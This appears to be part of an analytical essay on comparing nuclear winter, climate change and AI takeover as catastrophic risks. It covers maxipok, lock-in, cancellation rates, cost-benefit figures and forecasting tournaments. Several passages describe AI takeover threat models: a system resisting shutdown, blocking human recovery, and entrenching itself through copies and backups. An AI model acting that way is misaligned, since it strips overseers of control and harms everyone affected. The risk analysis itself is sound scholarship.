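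One reason for optimism is Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that countries innovate for longer when many people share in government. Such countries would tend to come out ahead after a disaster, even if chance favoured others at first. Tomasik finds this plausible but thinks that technology is more inevitable than democracy, since the threat of war forces every state to keep up technologically. He cites China as an advanced country that is not a democracy. Peasants also fared differently in eastern and western Europe after the Black Death, which suggests that the same shock can strengthen or weaken the powerful.

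Tomasik's argument is stronger if civilisation's present course is good. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), William MacAskill writes that even if humanity survives, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. If he is right, civilisation would have less to lose and more to gain from a disaster that changed its course. But a random change is still more likely to do harm if there are many more ways to make institutions worse than to make them better.

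In 2015 Tomasik added a note saying he had become less hopeful about his conclusion that people who care only about reducing suffering should want to prevent catastrophes, because some disasters, such as the release of an engineered disease, might kill everyone, and extinction would also prevent future suffering. The note concerns an unusual moral view, and in it he does not withdraw his claim that disasters make compromise harder. He also says that nobody should ever support a catastrophe, even if its long-run effects looked good.

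### Whether a shock could improve institutions

Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. Tomasik compares this to vaccination, in which a smaller harm protects against a greater one. He also cites the 1954 Robbers Cave experiment, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced a problem neither could solve alone. In the same way, a worsening climate might push governments to build institutions they could later use to manage AI.

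Tomasik calls this very speculative and thinks that wars usually lead to more wars. He doubts that the Second World War would have happened without the First. The League of Nations, founded after the First, failed to keep the peace. The two world wars thus had very different results, so what happened after 1945 is weak evidence about what would follow the next war.

A shock seems more likely to unite people when none of them caused it. The boys in the experiment could not blame each other for their shared problem, and governments could not blame each other for an asteroid or a new disease that arose naturally. But after a nuclear war, survivors would know who had attacked them. They might still cooperate, as France and West Germany did within a few years of 1945, but both countries feared the Soviet Union and had American support.

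People can sometimes learn the same lesson from a near miss as from a disaster, without the deaths. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and agreed with Britain to ban most nuclear tests. If fear of disaster can bring about such agreements, the possible benefits of a real catastrophe are a poor reason to worry less about one.

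### The dispute over Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do the most good for everyone, present and future, should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok and described it as at best a rule of thumb. Someone who follows it can still care a great deal about world wars and pandemics, because these may be existential risk factors. But they would ignore any lasting harm too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

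MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that this leaves out too much. They divide the effect of an action into two parts. The same formula works for a disaster:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The 0 marks the world without the disaster, and the 1 the world with it. If the war that raises later risk from 10% to 15% also makes the surviving futures 4% worse, K falls from 100 to 96. The first part of the loss is then 0.05 × 100, or 5, and the second is 0.85 × 4, or 3.4. Someone who used Bostrom's rule would miss about 40% of the total harm.

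Bostrom's rule could even lead people to make the future worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could soon have weapons capable of killing everyone, and that a strong world government would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to zero. But the government would be somewhat authoritarian, making the whole future 5% less valuable. A follower of the rule would support it, even though the future's expected value would fall from 99 to 95.

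Bostrom recognised that his concept is less useful if futures vary smoothly from bad to good. MacAskill and Assadi therefore focus on the assumption that nearly all futures are either almost worthless or almost ideal. One argument for it is that any decent civilisation would eventually discover and pursue what is best. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is best and not care. Another is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. They reply that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, so futures could still range from good to terrible. They are undecided about a further claim, that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that a future without it would be almost worthless.

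Even if that claim is true, several groups might divide the resources of space between them, and only some might use their share well. The value of the future could then fall anywhere between almost nothing and the ideal, depending on the division. Suppose a war reduces the share held by a bloc with good values from 60% to 50%, and the remaining resources produce almost nothing of value. The future loses about a sixth of its value, even though civilisation recovers and nobody would call the war an existential catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists preventing catastrophes short of extinction alongside projects such as space governance and rights for AI systems.

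In a good reply to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument on the EA Forum, one reader suggests that most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such an outcome already counts as an existential catastrophe. If the reader is right, a disaster's effects on power and values would mostly either fade or cause a loss so great that Bostrom's rule covers it, and losses like the 4% in the example would be rare.

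The reader admits that a division of resources between good and bad groups would be an exception. Its importance depends on the number of groups. Another comment on the post points out that with a vast number of groups, differences would average out and no single event could change the total much. But if there were only two or three great powers, a war could change it considerably. Military power and AI development are now concentrated enough to make a future with few powers at least as plausible, so the reply narrows MacAskill and Assadi's objection but doesn't refute it.

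The rule also has a practical defence. According to a further comment, rival governments might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should shape the future. A government that tried to improve the future by its own standards could start the kind of conflict Tomasik fears.

### How later events could cancel the effects

All these arguments need the effects of a disaster to last. Tarsney examines what happens if later events cancel them. He mainly studies efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe, but he intends his model to cover lasting changes to institutions and moral values too. If there is a constant rate r at which such events occur, the share of the effect that one can expect to remain after t years is

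e^(−rt)

At a cancellation rate of 0.1% a year, half the effect is expected to be gone after about 700 years (ln 2 / 0.001 ≈ 693), and about one part in 22,000 to remain after 10,000 years. Adding up the expected effect over every future year gives 1/0.001, or 1,000 years' worth of the original effect. A war that made life 4% worse would therefore do as much total harm as losing 40 years of civilisation. If its effect lasted undiminished for a million years, the harm would equal the loss of 40,000 years.

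A disaster's effect can disappear in two ways. Suppose a disaster replaces a democracy with a dictatorship. The dictatorship might later fall, or the democracy might have become a dictatorship even without the disaster. If each change has a 0.05% chance per year, the difference between the two histories fades at 0.1% a year, the sum of the two rates. Even a very stable dictatorship therefore makes little long-run difference if one was likely to arise anyway.

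Tarsney uses the model to compare two ways to spend $1 million. One is a public health programme that gives people 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next thousand years. If humanity later settles other stars, reducing the risk of catastrophe does more expected good than the health programme when the cancellation rate is below about 0.0135% a year. At 0.1%, it does only about 1/2,900 as much. If humanity stays in the solar system, the rate must be below roughly one in 80 million a year for reducing the risk to do more expected good.

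These thresholds are strict partly because Tarsney chose assumptions to favour the health programme. He assumes, for example, that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. With more generous figures for the effect of the money and the value of life in the solar system, the threshold without space settlement rises to about 0.6% a year. An effect that fades at 0.1% a year could then still be worth the money.

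Nobody knows the rate, and this uncertainty raises the expected importance of distant effects. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million a year. The expected total is then 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 11,000 years' worth of the original effect. More than 90% of that comes from the unlikely lower rate. Tarsney warns that the argument for prioritising the distant future may depend on small chances of enormous results, and many people are unwilling to base decisions on those.

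### Why extinction and lock-in fade more slowly

Greaves and Tarsney point out that there is a clear reason why the effects of extinction and other existential catastrophes would last, while the case for most other long-run effects is far more speculative. After extinction, nobody would be left to undo it. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, but Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that the chance is no more than one in a million a year. At that rate, it would take about 700,000 years for half the effect to disappear.

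Even the expected effect of extinction fades over time, because humanity might have died out later anyway. If humanity would otherwise have faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, it would have had only about a 50% chance of surviving the next 700 years. Extinction today would mean an expected loss of a million years only if the annual risk would otherwise have fallen far below 0.1%.

Lock-in can keep both histories stable. Suppose advanced AI systems will permanently enforce a constitution, and a war decides which bloc writes it. Neither bloc's constitution would later turn into the other's, so the difference between them could last as long as civilisation does. MacAskill and Assadi explain that AI systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and compare later versions with the original to check that their goals had not changed. They also expect that a group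 settled around another star could defend itself against a much stronger attacker because of the huge distances between stars. The first division of space might then last indefinitely. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

Such arrangements might not be permanent. A comment on *Against Maxipok* notes that an AI system would keep learning, and that new evidence could change how it understood the concepts in its instructions. If this gave a locked-in constitution even a 0.01% chance of breaking down each year, half its expected effect would be gone in about 7,000 years. A participant in the forum discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* (2021) concluded from Tarsney's model that existential risks other than extinction should have slightly lower priority.

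If permanent arrangements are possible, a disaster can change the long-run future even if its effect on power lasts only until somebody makes such an arrangement. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who at first can hold power for only ten years. He uses that time to find ways to stay for another twenty, during which he gains advanced AI that can keep his regime in place permanently.

The same reasoning applies to less extreme changes. Suppose half of a war's effect on the balance of power disappears every 50 years, and there is a 20% chance that lock-in happens exactly 50 years after the war. Then the expected permanent effect from lock-in at that time is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the original effect. If lock-in instead came 300 years after the war, less than 2% of the original effect would remain.

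## The case for and against treating the three dangers as comparable

A change locked in by AI systems might last as long as civilisation, while the soot of a nuclear winter would clear within years or decades. The three dangers also differ in how fast they would develop, how much evidence there is about them and how much people can learn from smaller failures.

| | Nuclear winter | Climate change | AI takeover |
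|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | War in hours or days, famine over years | Decades to centuries | Sudden or gradual |
| Evidence for likelihood | Crises and false alarms, but no full-scale war | Measurements and models, weaker for the worst cases | Arguments, tests and recent incidents |
| Usable near misses | Several, mostly for a launch or a wider war | None yet; ozone loss is the closest parallel | None; the 2026 incidents were warnings |
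| Worst plausible damage | More than five billion deaths | Mass death through famine and war | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
| Prospects of recovery | Probably good, but untested | Mixed, since some changes last for millennia | None, if the takeover lasts |
| Scope for learning by trial | Good for alarms, none for a full-scale war | Fair, because damage grows gradually | Good for weak systems, perhaps none for strong ones |

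People can call the three dangers comparable without thinking they are alike, as long as they think all three can be measured on a common scale well enough to guide decisions.

### Reasons to compare them

Governments divide limited money and attention among these dangers whether or not anybody compares them. A minister who funds flood defences but turns down an AI safety programme has implicitly judged their relative value. One objection is that the resources are not interchangeable, since a glaciologist can't quickly become an expert on missile warning, and much climate spending also buys cheaper power or cleaner air. But a government can move next year's money more easily than it can retrain its scientists, so the argument for comparing the dangers still applies to new spending.

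A comparison also needs a common unit, such as the chance that a danger kills five billion people this century. This unit can be applied to all three dangers, but the result depends partly on which loss is measured. *Global Existential Risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes a 2022 US law that defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A permanent AI takeover that left everyone alive would not meet that definition, but Ord would count it as an existential risk if it destroyed humanity's potential.

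Some of the same weaknesses also leave society vulnerable to more than one of the dangers. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that a catastrophe that disrupted supplies of power and food would quickly make cities uninhabitable. Suppose a food reserve would save 10 million expected lives from nuclear winter and 8 million from failed harvests in a warmer climate, while a better missile warning system would, for the same money, save 12 million from nuclear war. An agency responsible only for nuclear war would choose the warning system, but one that considered both dangers would choose the reserve.

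A food reserve would do little against AI takeover, but trust between governments helps with all three dangers, because states that can check each other's promises could agree to limit warheads, emissions or the training of dangerous AI systems. Some measures also reduce two dangers directly. For example, Shulman and Thornley repeat a recommendation to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, which would remove one way an AI fault could start a war.

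### A cost-benefit argument about people alive today

Shulman and Thornley compare dangers using the method that American agencies use to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost. They apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, but not to climate change. In their argument, they give no weight to people who would exist only in the distant future.

They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 10% for one from AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

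1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that each of these disasters would kill at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they believe, cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, this would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Even at $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that all of the benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year,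 which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if it benefited no one else.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is the weakest number. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They offer no data for this claim, though they call it a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic.

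Two other assumptions probably make the benefit too large. A nuclear war would kill five billion people only if it caused a nuclear winter close to Xia's worst case, and the National Academies give reasons to doubt that it would. An AI takeover might also leave most people alive. If both objections are right, the expected deaths from war and AI are lower, perhaps by a lot.

The case for spending on these two dangers can hold even if the risk estimates are much too high, however, because most of the money in the package goes to defences against disease. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs, of which they expect no more than $10 billion to go to nuclear measures and up to another $10 billion to AI safety. By their arithmetic, $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a disaster with five billion deaths by 1 in 65,000 per decade. The spending needs to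 remove only about 0.15% of the risk if Ord's 10% is right, but about 15%, which is much harder, if the true risk is a hundred times smaller. People can therefore disagree about the danger by a factor of ten and still support the same programme.

Applying the same test to climate change would take some care. American agencies have judged climate policies by the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm that carbon dioxide emissions cause. Under President Biden, the estimate included harm to people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation counts only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Comparing the two results directly would therefore exaggerate the relative importance of climate change.

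Shulman and Thornley's method also has a drawback for anyone who cares about lasting harm, because it counts deaths among people now alive but gives no extra weight to a disaster from which humanity never recovers. They accept this because they think voters would reject extreme sacrifices for future generations, and because they expect their package to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a more demanding policy would. They make an exception for refuges designed to help civilisation recover. These do little for people today, so they suggest funding them only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

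### RAND's decision not to rank by probability

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. In RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, written for the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six dangers. They concluded that human activity had been increasing the overall risk and would probably keep increasing it over the next decade. They were too uncertain about AI to say how much its risk would change.

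Their findings on likelihood show why they did not rank the three dangers. They found published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They judged that 2°C of warming was likely and would be catastrophic for some regions but not for the world, and they put the chance of more than 4°C below 1%. That last figure looks low beside a central projection of 2.8°C under current policies, unless it covers only the 30 years that Congress asked about, which would leave out the period when warming would be worst. They gave no figure for AI because they found little data or rigorous modelling.

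Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on probabilities. For new or poorly understood dangers, they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a careful survey of experts. They also think a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because the dangers arise in different ways. Scientists can study craters and track asteroids, but they have no similar evidence for AI takeover. Two estimates of 1% may look the same even though a single discovery could multiply one by ten and leave the other almost unchanged. Willis and colleagues instead describe how each danger could unfold and where people could intervene.

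This is a good objection to precise rankings, but it doesn't rule out rough ones. An analyst can give a range, explain the evidence for it and test whether a decision would change anywhere within it. Shulman and Thornley often need to show only that a risk exceeds some low value, which is far easier than estimating the risk precisely.

Willis and colleagues also compare the dangers, placing them on a chart according to how widely the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. They recommend detailed plans for the dangers with adequate evidence, and research to reduce the uncertainty about the others. This is difficult to apply to AI takeover because the decisive evidence might be a takeover. A government that waited for evidence as good as it has on asteroids could wait too long. Willis and colleagues recognise the general problem, and warn against looking for solutions only where it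 is easiest to look.

### Degrees and thresholds

Each fraction of a degree of warming does some damage, so climate change has no single point at which it happens, and one cannot give its probability as one can for a nuclear launch. AI takeover is closer to having such a point, because humans either can still regain control or cannot.

A comparison that uses a single death-toll cut-off can therefore mislead. Suppose a gradual danger is certain to kill 20 million people, and a sudden one has a 1% chance of killing five billion. The expected deaths are 20 million and 50 million. But someone who counts only disasters with at least five billion deaths will score the gradual danger at zero.

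One solution is to estimate the chance of passing each of several levels of loss, as Willis and colleagues do for asteroids. They expect an asteroid large enough to devastate a city about every 100 years, a country about every 100,000 years and the world about every ten million years. Analysts could describe warming in the same way, with separate chances of more than one million, 100 million and five billion deaths. The figures would be much less reliable than those for asteroids, but nobody would have to choose a single point at which warming becomes a catastrophe.

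AI may also do harm gradually. RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries less about a sudden event than about small harms that build up and weaken the institutions people depend on. He suggests that AI, like climate change, might be a "slow-moving catastrophe". If he is right, the two dangers have more in common than the threshold objection implies, and governments might have years to notice the loss of control and reverse it.

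Climate change and AI takeover would still differ in what partial success achieves. Half a degree less warming does some good however hot the world becomes, but a safeguard that stops nine attempted takeovers has prevented no lasting loss of control if the tenth succeeds. However, people have to choose safeguards before they know how many attempts there will be. At that stage, they can compare the expected benefit of lowering the chance of a takeover with the expected benefit of less warming.

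### Why a takeover could be harder to reverse

After a nuclear war, survivors would face hunger, cold and perhaps conflict with one another, but the soot would fall out of the sky at the same rate whatever they did. An AI system that had taken control might actively prevent people from recovering. Shulman and Thornley give a reason for a system to resist being shut down, and it would still apply after a takeover, because people who regained power might shut the system down.

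Suppose survivors have a chance q of recovering in any given century. If they do not die out and q stays the same, their chance of recovering within n centuries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, they have a 99.5% chance of recovering within 5,000 years, even if they fail for many generations first. If an AI system found and stopped nearly every attempt, so that q was 0.01%, their chance over the same period would be about 0.5%. Opposition from a capable system matters so much because it would remove the advantage of having many tries.

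An AI system might also make recovery impossible without trying to. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes one that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and causes human extinction because it is indifferent to human survival.

Climate change falls between nuclear winter and AI takeover in how hard it would be to recover from. Much of the warming would last for centuries after emissions stopped, and a lost ice sheet would not return when temperatures fell. Survivors could not simply wait for the problem to pass, as they could wait for the soot of a nuclear winter to clear. But their attempts to adapt would not be met with deliberate opposition, whereas an AI that had taken over might learn from such attempts and find ways to defeat them.

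The recovery measures that Willis and colleagues list fit this pattern. For nuclear war, they suggest stores of food and medicine and plans to keep a government working. For climate change, they suggest expanding existing methods. For AI, they write that recovery measures are "not applicable" because it is so uncertain how a disaster could unfold. This uncertainty does not show that recovery would be impossible.

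The claim that takeover is harder to reverse is also partly true by definition, since only a lasting loss of control counts as a takeover. A fairer comparison would be between the share of serious AI attempts to gain control that would succeed for good and the share of nuclear wars from which civilisation would never recover. An early attempt might well fail, because the system would need electricity, chips and working factories, and at first it would probably depend on people to maintain them. In 2026, OpenAI could still shut down the model behind the July attack. A later system that ran in many places and controlled its own supply of power and machinery would be much harder to remove.

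Ord considers AI a much greater existential risk than nuclear war mainly because he believes humanity would recover from nearly all full-scale nuclear wars. He reaches his 10% for AI by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. His figure for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times lower. But he thinks a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an existential catastrophe from AI, so likelihood accounts for a factor of only two. The remaining factor of 50 comes from his belief about recovery. Someone who accepted his other figures but thought that one nuclear war in five would permanently ruin humanity's future would consider AI only ten times as great a risk.

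Irreversibility is therefore a reason to give each danger its own chance of recovery. The dangers can still be compared, but the result depends on chances that nobody has measured.

### Estimates of extinction and existential catastrophe

Published estimates often measure different losses under similar names. For example, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) presents Ord's estimates for climate change and nuclear war as chances of human extinction. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, a broader category, so his estimates for extinction alone would probably be lower.

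Ord intended his numbers to show only the right order of magnitude, and large errors could still change his ranking. If his estimate is ten times too high for AI and ten times too low for nuclear war, both risks are 1%. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that other scholars have called Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high.

The most ambitious attempt to collect estimates from a group was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in the near future. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with fellow experts or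 fellow superforecasters, and finally debated them in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours doing this.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives Ord's estimates and the tournament's median forecasts, for which experts answered in their own fields. The tournament's main results did not include a separate figure for climate change.

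| Estimate | Loss | Period | Nuclear war | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.55% | 3% | No figure |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | No figure |
| Experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | By 2100 | 8% | 12% | No figure |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | By 2100 | 4% | 2.1% | No figure |

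The experts' estimates of extinction risk are seven to eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, explains that the organisers had hoped discussion would lead the two groups to agree, but it did not. The experts may know things that the superforecasters don't. They may also have chosen their field because they were already worried about it.

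Despite this gap, both groups consider extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. For catastrophes, however, the experts rank AI first and the superforecasters rank nuclear war first. A government that wanted to prevent the deaths of hundreds of millions of people, and not only extinction, would therefore need to decide which group's ranking to trust.

The superforecasters' figures also imply that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with nearly one AI catastrophe in five. These ratios are rough, since they come from dividing one median by another, but they suggest that the superforecasters too expect humanity to survive most nuclear wars and fear that an AI catastrophe would be more likely to end in extinction. Their extinction forecasts exclude takeovers with many survivors, which may partly explain why their figure for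 AI is much lower than Ord's.

Past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Skill at predicting events three years ahead may not carry over to predicting extinction by 2100, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored because nobody would be alive to do it. The forecasts are also old by the standards of AI, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

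In surveys, AI researchers have generally put the risk from AI higher than the superforecasters did. Shulman and Thornley report a 2022 survey in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. In a later survey of 2,778 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome, depending on how the question was worded. The large effect of wording suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

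Individual estimates vary far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments made people more worried, or because worried people were more likely to read them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two camps in the same survey, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

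According to a revised version of that paper, the average forecast on Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. The figure isn't broken down by danger, so it can't be used to rank them. It is close to the 6% that the tournament's experts gave for extinction from all causes and well above the superforecasters' 1%, though a few very worried forecasters can raise an average.

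In every estimate in the table, AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction or existential catastrophe, by a factor of between five and 100. Climate change's rank is less certain because only Ord gives a figure for it, which is the same as his figure for nuclear war. If that figure covers only the direct effects of warming, climate change could rank above nuclear war if warming made war between great powers even slightly more likely.
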